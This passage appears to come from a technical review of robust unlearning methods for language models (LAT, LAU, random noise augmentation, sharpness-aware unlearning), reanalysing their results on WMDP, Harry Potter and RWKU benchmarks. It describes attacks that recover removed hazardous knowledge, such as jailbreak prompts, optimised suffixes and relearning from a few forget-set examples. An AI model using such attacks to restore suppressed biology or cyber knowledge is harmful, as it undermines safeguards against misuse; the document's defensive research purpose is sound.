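where p_j is the probability that the perturbed model gives to the j-th token of the forget text. The paper's main text prints this loss without the minus sign, which would train the model to remember; the appendix has it right. Training also includes the prediction loss on Wikipedia text and some ordinary instruction-following data, the latter to keep it stable.

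This is gentler than the gradient ascent described earlier, whose loss had no lower bound, because the loss here cannot fall below zero. Each token's gradient equals its gradient under plain gradient ascent multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Training therefore pushes a token's probability down less as the token becomes improbable, much as in NPO, but without a reference model.

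As with NPO, the adversary can restart training on text that only seems forgotten. If it finds a perturbation that raises a token's probability from 0.01 back to 0.5, the weight increases about a hundredfold.

### One training step of RMU-LAT

RMU-LAT adds the same adversary to RMU. Other researchers have since tested it as one of eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025).

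1. Draw a batch of hazardous text from the forget set and a batch of harmless Wikipedia text from the retain set.
2. Run the hazardous text through the model up to the point just before the RMU layer, the layer at which the method compares activations with c·u.
3. Hold the weights fixed, add δ to the activations there, and run the rest of the network to its output. Measure how badly the model predicts the actual words of the hazardous text.
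4. Move δ in the direction that lowers this loss, shrink it if it exceeds the budget, and repeat for a set number of steps. The result is a perturbation that helps the model continue the hazardous text.
5. Keep δ in place and run the hazardous text through the RMU layer again. The forget loss is the squared distance between the resulting activations and c·u, with c = 6.5.
6. Run the harmless text with no perturbation. The retain loss is the squared distance between its activations in the new model and in the original, multiplied by 1,200.
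7. Add the two losses and update the weights of the RMU layer and the two layers before it.

Li and colleagues also used the values 6.5 and 1,200 for ordinary RMU on Zephyr-7B. In each of the three layers, the update changes only the weights of the MLP, the part that processes each token separately.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried several positions for the perturbation and found that the one just before the RMU layer worked best. When they attacked an earlier layer, they had to shrink the perturbation budget because otherwise the adversary prevented the model from unlearning at all.

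The position of δ seems to matter because it determines whether any trainable weights come after it. The paper's formula writes the forget loss as the squared length of M(t) + δ − c·u, where M(t) is the activation at the RMU layer for token t. Read literally, the formula adds δ after the last trainable weight, so the weights could reduce the loss only by offsetting δ in advance. If δ enters one layer earlier, as the text describes, it passes through a layer that is being trained, and that layer can learn to map perturbed and unperturbed hazardous text to the same activation.

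The inner loop may also suffer from the vanishing gradient that Dang and colleagues described for suffix searches. The adversary acts before the RMU layer, but its loss is computed at the output, so the gradient has to pass back through that layer. The residual stream helps by carrying δ past the layer's own computation, unless the trained weights cancel it. As the weights get better at cancelling δ, the gradient available to the search weakens. Towards the end of training, a failed inner search may therefore be as hard to interpret as a failed suffix search.

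### Harry Potter under fixed prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested forgetting on Llama-2-7B-chat. They used WHP, their name for Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method, which produced the Harry Potter model that Schwinn and colleagues attacked. WHP replaces the distinctive details in the books with generic ones and fine-tunes the model on the rewritten text. Sheshadri and colleagues' own baseline, WHP-C, also trains the model to predict the original books badly. WHP-C-LAT adds an adversary that perturbs the activations to make the original text likely again, so comparing it with WHP-C isolates the adversary's effect.

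They measured familiarity, the average score of the completions as judged by GPT-4. A completion scores 1 if it contains details unique to Harry Potter that weren't in the prompt, 0.2 if it only turns to wizards and fantasy, and 0 otherwise. Besides the basic version, they ran the test in Spanish, with a jailbreak prompt that makes an emotional appeal, and with either a three-paragraph summary of the series or the first ten lines of the first book in context.

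| Familiarity | Basic | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Book text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| WHP | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| WHP-C | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| WHP-C-LAT | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

When the adversary was added, familiarity fell from 0.116 to 0.039 with the summary in context and from 0.066 to 0.034 under the jailbreak prompt. These two differences and the one in Spanish are each around five times their standard error. The difference on the basic test is a little over two standard errors, and there is no clear difference with book text in context.

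Part of LAT's gain with the summary in context only makes up for WHP-C having done worse there than plain WHP. Compared with WHP, LAT lowers familiarity from 0.071 to 0.039. Most of the total reduction came without an adversary, since WHP-C alone had removed four fifths of the original model's familiarity with the summary in context, and LAT raised that to 93%.

All five conditions use prewritten prompts, so they don't test WHP-C-LAT against prompts chosen by an optimiser. The soft prompts and repeated attempts that Schwinn and colleagues used would have been a much harder test. The results do show that the activation adversary helps against rewordings, a foreign language and reminders in context, none of which it was trained on.

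### Hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B

For the second test, Sheshadri and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology and cyber material from Zephyr-7B, running each method with three random seeds. The forget set consists of documents, but the test uses multiple-choice questions, so a method can't score well by suppressing the exact format seen in training.

The ordinary RMU models averaged 31.9% on biology and 28.4% on cyber, close to what Li and colleagues had reported, which suggests that the baseline was fair. RMU-LAT lowered the scores to 25.0% and 24.4%, which is what guessing would produce. Adding the adversary to gradient ascent (GA) lowered biology from 37.4% to 26.9% and cyber from 30.1% to 29.6%. General ability, measured by MMLU, was about a point lower with RMU-LAT than with RMU, but higher with GA-LAT than with GA.

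The paper describes GA-LAT as beating GA by a large margin on every evaluation, but the difference on cyber is only half a point. The other differences are larger but rest on few runs. A standard error calculated from three runs is unreliable, so a difference should be about three or four standard errors, rather than the usual two, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. RMU's 4.0-point difference on cyber is about three and a half standard errors. Its 6.9-point difference on biology is only about two and a half, because the ordinary RMU models varied a good deal from one seed to the next. GA's 10.5-point difference on biology is just under two standard errors.

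Even so, the adversary likely deepened the forgetting on plain questions. Every difference has the expected sign, and a model that starts at 31.9% has real room to fall before it reaches chance. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues then attacked the weights by fine-tuning the unlearned model for 20 iterations on a single batch of two examples, drawn at random from the relevant forget set. They tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 iterations and report the highest of the three scores.

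The GA models' biology score rose from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the original model's 62.5%. Two documents can't teach a model the answers to a thousand biology questions, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights already.

To summarise the attack, the paper uses the share of the lost accuracy that relearning restores:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after relearning} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

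On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude from this that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. Co-author Stephen Casper said the same in a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*.

The averages can be rebuilt from the published scores. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cyber.

| Method and subject | After unlearning | After relearning | Rise in points | Gap closed |
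|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| GA-LAT, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| GA, cyber | 30.1% | 42.2% | 12.1 | 92% |
| GA-LAT, cyber | 29.6% | 40.0% | 10.4 | 76% |
| RMU, biology | 31.9% | 50.3% | 18.4 | 60% |
| RMU-LAT, biology | 25.0% | 43.0% | 18.0 | 48% |
| RMU, cyber | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT, cyber | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

The last column gives the paper's two averages, to within rounding, but the column before it shows that relearning raised scores by about as much on average with the adversary as without it. Over the four pairs, the average rise was 15.7 points without the adversary and 15.9 with it. RMU's cyber score rose by 6.6 points in both cases. On biology, GA rose by 25.6 points and GA-LAT by 28.5.

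So the improvement in the gap measure comes entirely from its denominator. The hardened models had lost more accuracy before relearning, which makes the same rise a smaller share of the loss. They were on average 5.5 points below their ordinary counterparts before relearning and 5.3 points below afterwards, so their lower final accuracy is largely due to their lower starting point.

This counts as resistance if 20 iterations of relearning normally recover a fixed share of whatever a model has suppressed. A model that suppressed more should then regain more points, and the hardened models regained fewer than expected. If 20 iterations normally recover a fixed number of points, the adversary made no difference. The paper reports the measure that suits the first assumption, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to the second.

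Comparing the rises in biology score may understate LAT's benefit for GA. The GA models regained their full original score, so they had little room to rise further, while the GA-LAT models were still 7 points below the original after the same treatment. Without that ceiling, the GA models might have gained more than the GA-LAT models. The ceiling can't explain why the rises match for RMU, because those models stayed well below the original score in every case.

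For someone worried about misuse, the final score matters more than how the model reached it, and the hardened models have the advantage in all four pairs. No single pair is strong evidence. For RMU, the largest advantage is on biology, 50.3% against 43.0%, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points. That difference of 7.3 points is smaller than its own standard error, which is the square root of 5.8² + 7.4², or about 9.4 points. The other three differences are between 1.5 and 2 standard errors. Four results in the same direction would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but the RMU-LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released covers biology and cyber together, so the two scores for each method probably come from the same trained models.

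A better experiment would match the starting points. One could run ordinary RMU for longer, or with stronger settings, until it also scored 25% on biology, and then retrain both models on the same two examples to see how much knowledge returns. If the hardened model still ended lower, the adversary would have added something that more unlearning alone doesn't. The closest published comparison is GA on cyber, where the two models start half a point apart and the hardened one ends 2.2 points lower. That is weak evidence for LAT, at about one and a half standard errors, and the GA-LAT models' starting scores varied so much between seeds that the starting points match only approximately.

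Both kinds of model remained easy to attack. Relearning from two examples raised RMU-LAT's biology score from chance to 43%, almost halfway back to the original model's score. Sheshadri and colleagues call the ease of relearning surprising and see "much room for improvement". They hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and they say their results support this hypothesis but don't confirm it.

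### Tuning, stability and size

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT is hard to configure. The dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly influenced their results. To keep training stable, they had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle numerical errors that would otherwise have ruined a run. Training became unstable when they combined LAT with R2D2, which trains against suffixes, and they left the combination for later work.

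This sensitivity matters for the comparisons above because the hardened models had extra settings to tune, while ordinary RMU kept the settings of Li and colleagues. If the hardened models were tuned using WMDP scores, some of their advantage on those scores would come from the extra tuning.

Another experiment on Harry Potter suggests how much can depend on the set-up. An L2 budget limits the adversary equally in every direction of activation space, although activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used the variation between the original books and their generic rewrites to rescale the space before applying the budget. The adversary could then move further in directions where the two kinds of text differ. The researchers also trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the model's own weights.

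Most of LAT's advantage disappeared. With the summary in context, familiarity was 0.130 without the adversary and 0.119 with it. Under the jailbreak prompt, familiarity was 0.052 without it and 0.050 with it. Plain WHP, trained the same way, scored 0.085 with the summary, better than both. The model trained with the adversary kept slightly more general ability. The budget and the adapter changed together, so the results don't show which of them weakened the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues still think unlearning may suit this kind of rescaling particularly well.

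The experiments tested only residual-stream perturbations found by projected gradient descent, and only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A larger model may store the same fact in more places, so an adversary that attacks one layer with a fixed budget could miss more of them.

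## Latent adversaries for gradient ascent and NPO, and random noise in their place

Searching for the worst perturbation takes extra computation, and Sheshadri and colleagues found it hard to tune. The search may also be unnecessary, if any disturbance of the activations during training is enough. Yuan and colleagues built latent adversarial unlearning (LAU) to defend against their own suffix attack. Their experiments offer evidence on whether the search is needed, because they varied its length and included a run without it.

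### Replacing the prompt with a vector

Yuan and colleagues would ideally train against every prompt an attacker could write. Because any such prompt shifts the activations, they search for the shift instead. For a forget-set prompt x with answer y, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} L\big(\pi_{\theta_2}(\pi_{\theta_1}(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here L is the prediction loss on the answer, θ₁ is the part of the model before the perturbation, θ₂ is the part after it, and κ is the perturbation budget.

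Adding a vector to the residual stream is a rough approximation of training against prompts, and the budget is only one reason. In Llama models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix doesn't change the question's activations. The suffix adds new positions and affects only what comes after the question.

For each batch, training starts from a small random vector at layer 4, close to the input, and improves it with six gradient steps. It then updates the model's weights with the vector still in place. Yuan and colleagues don't report the value of κ.

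Kang and colleagues describe LAU and targeted LAT side by side, and the two are close relatives, since both adversaries try to make forget-set text likely again. LAU works with forget losses based on the probability of the answer, and Yuan and colleagues applied it to gradient ascent (GA) and NPO. Their formula for NPO contains prediction losses where Zhang and colleagues have probabilities. In the notation used earlier for NPO, with π_θ(y|x; δ) for the probability of the answer under the perturbation, the two new losses are

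$$\ell_{AdvGA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} \log \pi_\theta(y|x;\delta)$$

$$\ell_{AdvNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log\left(1+\left(\frac{\max_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa}\pi_\theta(y|x;\delta)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

For any given model weights, the same δ is the best attack on both losses, because both rise with the probability of the answer. AdvGA pushes down the probability of every text with equal force, as GA does, while in AdvNPO the force depends on how probable the text is under the attack compared with an *unperturbed* reference model.

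In the earlier example, NPO cut a text to a hundredth of its original probability, which left it with a weight of about 0.02 at β = 1. If the adversary brings the text back to half its original probability, the weight rises to 0.67, more than thirty times as much. AdvNPO also starts out stronger than NPO. The current and reference models are identical at the first step, but the perturbation raises the text's probability only under the current model, so the weight begins above 1. The adversary should therefore add more to NPO than to GA.

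### Scores on the forget set

Yuan and colleagues tested this on ten RWKU targets, training for one epoch on each. They generated the forget set by asking the original model about the target, and used the forget sets of unrelated people as the retain set. They ran each method with no retain loss, with ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, or with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. The scores below are ROUGE-L on the forget-set questions, averaged over the ten targets. The original Llama-3-8B scored 76.9 and the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2.

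| Forget loss and retain loss | Llama-3-8B | With adversary | Llama-3.1-8B | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, none | 68.4 | 57.2 | 52.4 | 30.2 |
| GA, prediction loss | 68.8 | 62.6 | 56.3 | 42.0 |
| GA, drift penalty | 66.1 | 54.0 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| NPO, none | 40.3 | 15.5 | 38.3 | 18.7 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 46.3 | 21.4 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 45.4 | 19.5 | 41.4 | 20.7 |

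The adversary lowered the score in all twelve comparisons. Yuan and colleagues report relative reductions, so they list the fall from 40.3 to 15.5 for NPO on Llama-3-8B (24.8 points) as 61.5%. Their abstract claims an improvement of "over 53.5%", which is close to the average for the six NPO comparisons, about 54%. The six GA comparisons average only about 22%.

This fits the expectation that NPO would gain more. But if the adversary keeps NPO's weights high, AdvNPO is simply training harder on the forget set, and ordinary NPO might reach the same score with a higher learning rate or a second epoch. Yuan and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Scores on neighbouring facts give mixed evidence for this explanation. With GA and no retain loss on Llama-3.1, they fell by almost the same proportion as scores on the forget set, as you would expect from harder training. With the prediction loss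 added, the forget-set score fell by 14 points and scores on neighbouring facts didn't fall.

The table is also better evidence of deeper forgetting than of robustness. RWKU includes adversarially worded questions, such as one in which the user claims to be a huge horror fan and asks which book first made Stephen King famous. If the adversary mainly taught resistance to attack, its benefit should be largest on these questions. With the adversary, NPO's score on Llama-3-8B fell by 23.3 points on them and by 24.3 on direct questions, while GA's fell by 8.0 and 16.4. On Llama-3.1, both methods' scores fell more on the adversarial questions than on the direct ones, but the difference was only 2 to 4 points.

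Yuan and colleagues also ran the twelve methods on MUSE's news articles, with a Llama-2-7B model. They trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best balance of forgetting and retained ability. Scores on questions about the articles fell in all six comparisons, by 6.5% to 35.1%, a smaller gain than on RWKU. The 35.1% drop was for plain NPO, which had already badly damaged the model, cutting its score on retained knowledge from 55.2 to 11.0.

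MUSE also has a privacy score, based on whether an outsider can tell that a model was trained on a particular text. A good method should score between −5% and 5%. The closest any adversarial version came was −82.2%, and adding the adversary to plain NPO moved the score from −25.4% to −95.5%. Evidently, an outsider may still be able to tell that a model was trained on an article after the model has stopped answering questions about it.

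### Under the suffix attack

To test robustness directly, Yuan and colleagues ran their suffix search against ten models trained with AdvNPO, in the setting where the attacker knows the test questions. The search raised the scores of ordinary NPO models by nearly twice as many points as those of the AdvNPO models. Suffixes found on the original model had worked almost as well as any others against ordinary NPO, but they had little effect on the AdvNPO models, however long the search ran.

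Since the ordinary models gained at most 15.25 points, the hardened ones must have gained about 8, which would take their score from about 15 to 24. The hardened models would thus reveal less under attack than the ordinary models do without one.

The attack restored about 42% of what unlearning had removed in the ordinary models and 13% in the hardened ones. The hardened models also regained fewer points, 8 compared with 15.25. This is a stronger result than in the relearning tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, where the hardened models regained a smaller share only because they had started lower. The hardened models look worse when the gain is measured against the starting score, since 8 points is about half of 15.5 and 15.25 points is under two fifths of 40.3, but that comparison penalises a model for having forgotten more.

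This result still covers only one attack. The search ran for at most 100 steps, while Li and colleagues used 2,500 against RMU, and Yuan and colleagues did not try soft prompts or relearning on the hardened models. Restoring a very improbable answer also takes a better suffix, so ordinary NPO trained down to the same 15.5 points might have resisted about as well.

### What the ablations show about the adversary

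Yuan and colleagues then varied the layer and the number of inner steps, using one unlearned Llama-3-8B model for each setting. They tested each model without an attack, on forget-set questions and on neighbouring facts.

The adversary helped most in the shallow layers, just above the embeddings. Its benefit shrank with depth until the model did no better than with ordinary NPO. Yuan and colleagues think shallow perturbations are easier to optimise because they have more influence on the output.

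A fixed budget could also explain this decline, just as it may explain why the adversary didn't help at the embedding layer. If κ was the same at every layer, a perturbation of suitable size at layer 4 would have been negligible beside the larger activations at layer 30, and the experiment measured the perturbation's relative size more than its position. Scaling the budget to the typical activation at each layer, as Xhonneux and colleagues did for embeddings, would separate the effects of size and position.

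As the number of inner steps increased from 0 to 8, the forget-set score fell and then rose again, though it stayed below that of ordinary NPO. So beyond some point, more steps made forgetting worse. That would be odd if the method worked simply by finding the worst perturbation, since more steps should get closer to it.

This could happen in at least two ways. The adversary may be so strong that the model cannot make the answer improbable and learns little from trying. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked an early layer. A longer search may also find vectors that supply the answer, the same risk as with targeted LAT. But the test involved no attack, so the extra steps may have made the model more robust even though its score on plain questions got worse.

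With zero search steps there is no adversary, and the model trains with a small random vector in its residual stream. This alone lowered the forget-set score below that of ordinary NPO, which suggests that part of LAU's benefit comes from disturbing the activations rather than from the search. A few search steps lowered the score further, so the search also seems to help, at least in this one model.

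### Random Noise Augmentation

If random vectors help, one could drop the adversary. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which uses only noise. Several of them had worked on the earlier analysis of RMU's vanishing gradient. RNA adds the noise in a different place from LAU and solves a different problem.

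An unlearned model can fail a harmless question because the question contains a word from the forget set. Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong option in questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set. In a question about a damaged facial nerve, for example, the virus appears among the possible symptoms. The change should make the questions slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did score slightly higher. The unlearned models did worse, in some cases no better than chance.

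Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. In an RMU model, words from the forget set act as triggers for the random vector, and a harmless question that contains one triggers the same response. They call the ability to withstand this *retain-robustness*, while LAU and LAT aim for forget-robustness.

RNA changes only the retain loss and needs no inner loop. With RMU, it adds fresh Gaussian noise δ, with mean zero and variance ν in each dimension, to the original model's activations on harmless text and uses the result as the target. With methods like NPO, the noise passes through the rest of the original model and changes the predictions that the retain loss uses as its target.

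The table gives some of the results for Zephyr-7B. The NPO runs used a drift penalty. DPO is a related method that also rewards the model for answers such as "I don't know".

| Accuracy (%) | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the forget-set word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| RMU with RNA | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| NPO with RNA | 27.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
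| DPO | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| DPO with RNA | 29.2 | 53.0 | 56.0 |

The noise recovered much of the lost accuracy with almost no loss on MMLU. It raised scores on the altered questions for all nine unlearning methods that Dang and colleagues tried, although they chose the amount of noise for each method by grid search. When they inserted phrases of two to sixteen words instead of a single term, RNA did not help RMU, though it still helped most of the other methods.

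### Why the noise might work

The theory behind RNA models a forget-set word as a random shift in the activations, with variance η. In an ordinary unlearned model this shift raises the loss on the right answer. Dang and colleagues then estimate the probability that, in an RNA model, the word no longer raises it:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\|g^{per}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

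The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations without the forget-set word, and g^per is the gradient with it. If the gradients are equally large and ν equals η, the formula gives a probability of 0.35. More noise raises the probability, but never above one half. Dang and colleagues see support for this in their experiments, where accuracy first rose and then declined as the noise increased.

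The derivation only weakly supports the method. It assumes that the finished model's activations are those of an ordinary unlearned model plus fresh noise, whereas RNA uses noise only during training. The limit of one half is hardly evidence of robustness, because with enough noise the loss is as likely to fall as to rise, whatever effect the word has. The proof also adds the two noise terms incorrectly. The formula has 1 + r, where r is the ratio of the gradients, but it should have √(1 + r²). With the correction, the probability in the example is 0.30.

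For RMU, a short calculation points to another explanation. Write z for the model's activations on harmless text, z_ref for the original's, and d for the number of dimensions. Averaged over the noise, the retain loss for each token is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|z-(z_{ref}+\delta)\|^2 = \|z-z_{ref}\|^2 + d\nu$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model's weights, so on average RNA pushes them in the same direction as ordinary RMU and only makes the individual updates noisier. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, takes smaller effective steps when gradients are noisy, so RNA may work partly by unlearning less.

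Dang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but several of their results fit it. WMDP accuracy rose with RNA for all nine methods, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, so every model forgot slightly less. They also ran RMU on MUSE at a strength that badly damaged the model. With the smallest amount of noise they tried, the model's score rose from 13.7 to 48.6 on forgotten articles and from 18.0 to 43.5 on retained ones. The noise reversed both the damage and the forgetting, which looks a lot like the effect of weaker unlearning. Dang and colleagues describe RNA as unsuited to such badly calibrated runs.

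This can't be the full explanation, because DPO gained 31 points on the altered questions and lost only 3.3 on WMDP. But a model that has barely unlearned will also do well on the altered questions. When Dang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, one version of NPO scored 58.7% on the altered questions and 51.9% on WMDP, close to the original model's WMDP score.

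RNA also made the forgetting easier to undo. After fine-tuning on between 5 and 1,000 samples from the forget set, RNA models regained the hazardous knowledge faster than ordinary unlearned models. They also generally regained more after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Results were mixed against attacks that edited the activations and against prompts found by a stronger version of GCG. With the GCG prompts, biology accuracy rose from 32.2% to 49.7% when RNA was added to NPO with a drift penalty, but fell from 52.9% to 32.4% when it was added to NPO with a squared-error retain loss.

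### Whether the perturbation has to be the worst case

RNA does poorly against relearning, but that doesn't show whether random vectors would work in LAU. RNA adds noise to the targets for harmless text, while LAU perturbs the model as it processes forget-set text, so one could fail where the other succeeds. LAU's run with zero inner steps is the only direct comparison between random and optimised vectors on forget-set text.

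There is a theoretical reason to expect the two to differ under attack. For small perturbations of the activations z, the loss that the model tries to raise is approximately

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} L(z+\delta) \approx L(z) - \kappa\,\|\nabla_z L\|$$

with an optimised vector. With random noise of variance σ² in each dimension, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, L(z+\delta) \approx L(z) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_z^2 L\big)$$

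In the first case, training favours a small gradient, which removes directions that would quickly bring the answer back. In the second case, random pushes in opposite directions cancel, so the gradient drops out and only the curvature remains. Dang and colleagues use the second formula to argue that random shifts raise the loss on forgotten text, provided the loss curves upwards. Their argument gives a reason for noise to deepen forgetting, but not for it to train the model to resist a push in its weakest direction.

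A random vector is also a very poor attack. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. It would have to be about 64 times as long as an optimised vector to push equally hard towards the forgotten answer.

The evidence suggests that lowering scores on plain questions doesn't require a worst-case search, since random noise achieves part of the reduction and too much search does harm. Whether a search is needed to resist an attack remains open. One could test this by training one model with random vectors and another with optimised vectors of the same length, stopping when their forget-set scores are equal, and running the suffix search on each. Yuan and colleagues had both kinds of model but report the attack only for the standard LAU setup. The optimised adversary has become a baseline for newer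 methods. *AGT^AO* (2026), for example, includes latent adversarial training among its comparisons, with a perturbation optimised to make forget-set text as likely as possible. Adding a random-vector version to such comparisons would take little extra compute, since it needs no inner loop.

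## Sharpness-aware unlearning, its derivation and its tests

Relearning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts and activation edits. Fan and colleagues measured how quickly relearning undoes NPO. Their unlearned Zephyr-7B answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, close to chance. After one epoch of training on 20 samples from the forget set, its accuracy was 43%. With 40 samples it was 61%, and with 60 it was 63%, almost exactly the original model's score.

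Sharpness-aware unlearning defends against fine-tuning attacks by putting a fine-tuning attacker in the inner loop of training. It uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 to improve models' performance on unseen data. SAM minimises the loss at the worst point near the current weights, which in unlearning is the point where the forgotten text has become most likely again.

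### From a relearning attack to a penalty on the gradient

Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker's relearning loss is the forget loss with its sign flipped, so the attacker tries to raise exactly what the developer tries to lower. If the weight change δ can have an L2 norm of at most ρ, the game becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

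For a small enough δ, the forget loss is roughly linear. Writing g for its gradient at the current weights,

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top g$$

The last term is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and uses the whole budget, so the best attack is

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Suppose the model had only two weights, the gradient was (3, 4) and ρ was 0.01. The gradient has length 5, so the attacker would move the weights by (0.006, 0.008), and the loss would rise by about 0.05. In general the rise is ρ times the length of the gradient. Substituting it back removes the inner maximum:

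$$\ell_f^{SAM}(\theta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

The developer now pays for a high forget loss and also for a steep one. One training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the forget loss on some forget-set text.
2. Move the weights temporarily by ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss again at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and compute the gradient of the retain loss there.
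5. Add the gradients from steps 3 and 4, with weight λ on the second, and update the original weights.

Step 3 requires an extra gradient pass but no second derivatives. To first order in ρ, the gradient at the moved weights is g + ρHv, where v is the direction of g and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The vector Hv describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in the attacker's direction, which is the curvature that matters for this attack. Differentiating the penalised loss above gives the same expression, so Step 3 keeps the curvature term and drops only terms of order ρ².

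The normalisation in step 2 also helps with NPO's vanishing weight, because the attacker moves the full distance ρ even when the gradient on a text is tiny.

### Why a flat minimum should help

Take a single weight, and suppose that unlearning has brought it to a minimum of the forget loss with curvature a. Moving the weight by r raises the loss by

$$\Delta \ell = \frac{a r^2}{2}$$

With r = 0.1, the rise is 0.5 when a = 100 and 0.005 when a = 1. The same small amount of fine-tuning does a hundred times more damage at the sharp minimum than at the flat one, which is why sharpness-aware unlearning aims for flat minima.

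In this example, the gradient is zero at the exact bottom of both the sharp and the flat valley, so the penalty ρ‖g‖ is zero there too. SAM steers training toward flat valleys only because training never settles exactly at the bottom. At a distance of 0.01 from it, the gradient is 1 in the sharp valley and 0.01 in the flat one, so the penalty is a hundred times larger in the sharp one. Fan and colleagues also argue that training drives Hv to zero as it converges, but this doesn't follow. If we ignore the retain loss, training stops where g + ρHv = 0, and the curvature term ρHv can be nonzero there because it cancels the gradient.

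### What a real attacker does differently

The derivation assumes that the attacker's loss is the negative of the forget loss. This is exactly true for gradient ascent, where the negative of the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss used in most fine-tuning. It is nearly true for NPO, whose gradient on any one text is the gradient-ascent gradient times a positive weight. SAM's normalisation cancels that weight when it attacks a single text, but in a batch, the texts that are still probable influence the attack more.

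With RMU, the simulated attacker has the same weakness as an untargeted latent adversary, because it pushes the activations away from the random target whether or not this helps the model predict virology text. SAM should therefore protect RMU less.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker stays close to the unlearned model's weights. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, which is a very short distance in a model with 7 billion weights. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate on its first step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the top of the range they searched for unlearning, an attacker using Adam would move about 0.84 in that step (10⁻⁵ times the square root of 7 billion), which is more than 80 times ρ.

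So even an exact solution of the inner problem would not guarantee any protection against ordinary fine-tuning, and SAM solves it only approximately, with one gradient step. If SAM protects a model, it must be because flattening the loss in a tiny neighbourhood also happens to flatten it well beyond that neighbourhood. A longer simulated attack would rely less on this effect but take much more compute.

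### Results on hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss.

- Randomised smoothing averages the forget loss over random Gaussian changes to the weights, three per step in these experiments.
- Gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss explicitly.
- Curvature regularisation penalises the difference between the gradient at the current weights and the gradient a short way along v.
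- Weight averaging leaves the loss alone and averages the model's weights over the later part of training, here every five steps from step 100 of 125.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so lower is better. The paper instead reports one minus accuracy. Each result after relearning is an average over five random draws of the relearning data.

| Accuracy (%) | Before attack | 20 samples, 1 epoch | 40 samples, 1 epoch | 60 samples, 1 epoch | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
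|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 37 | 41 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| Curvature regularisation | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 41 | 48 |
| Gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| Weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 39 | 57 |

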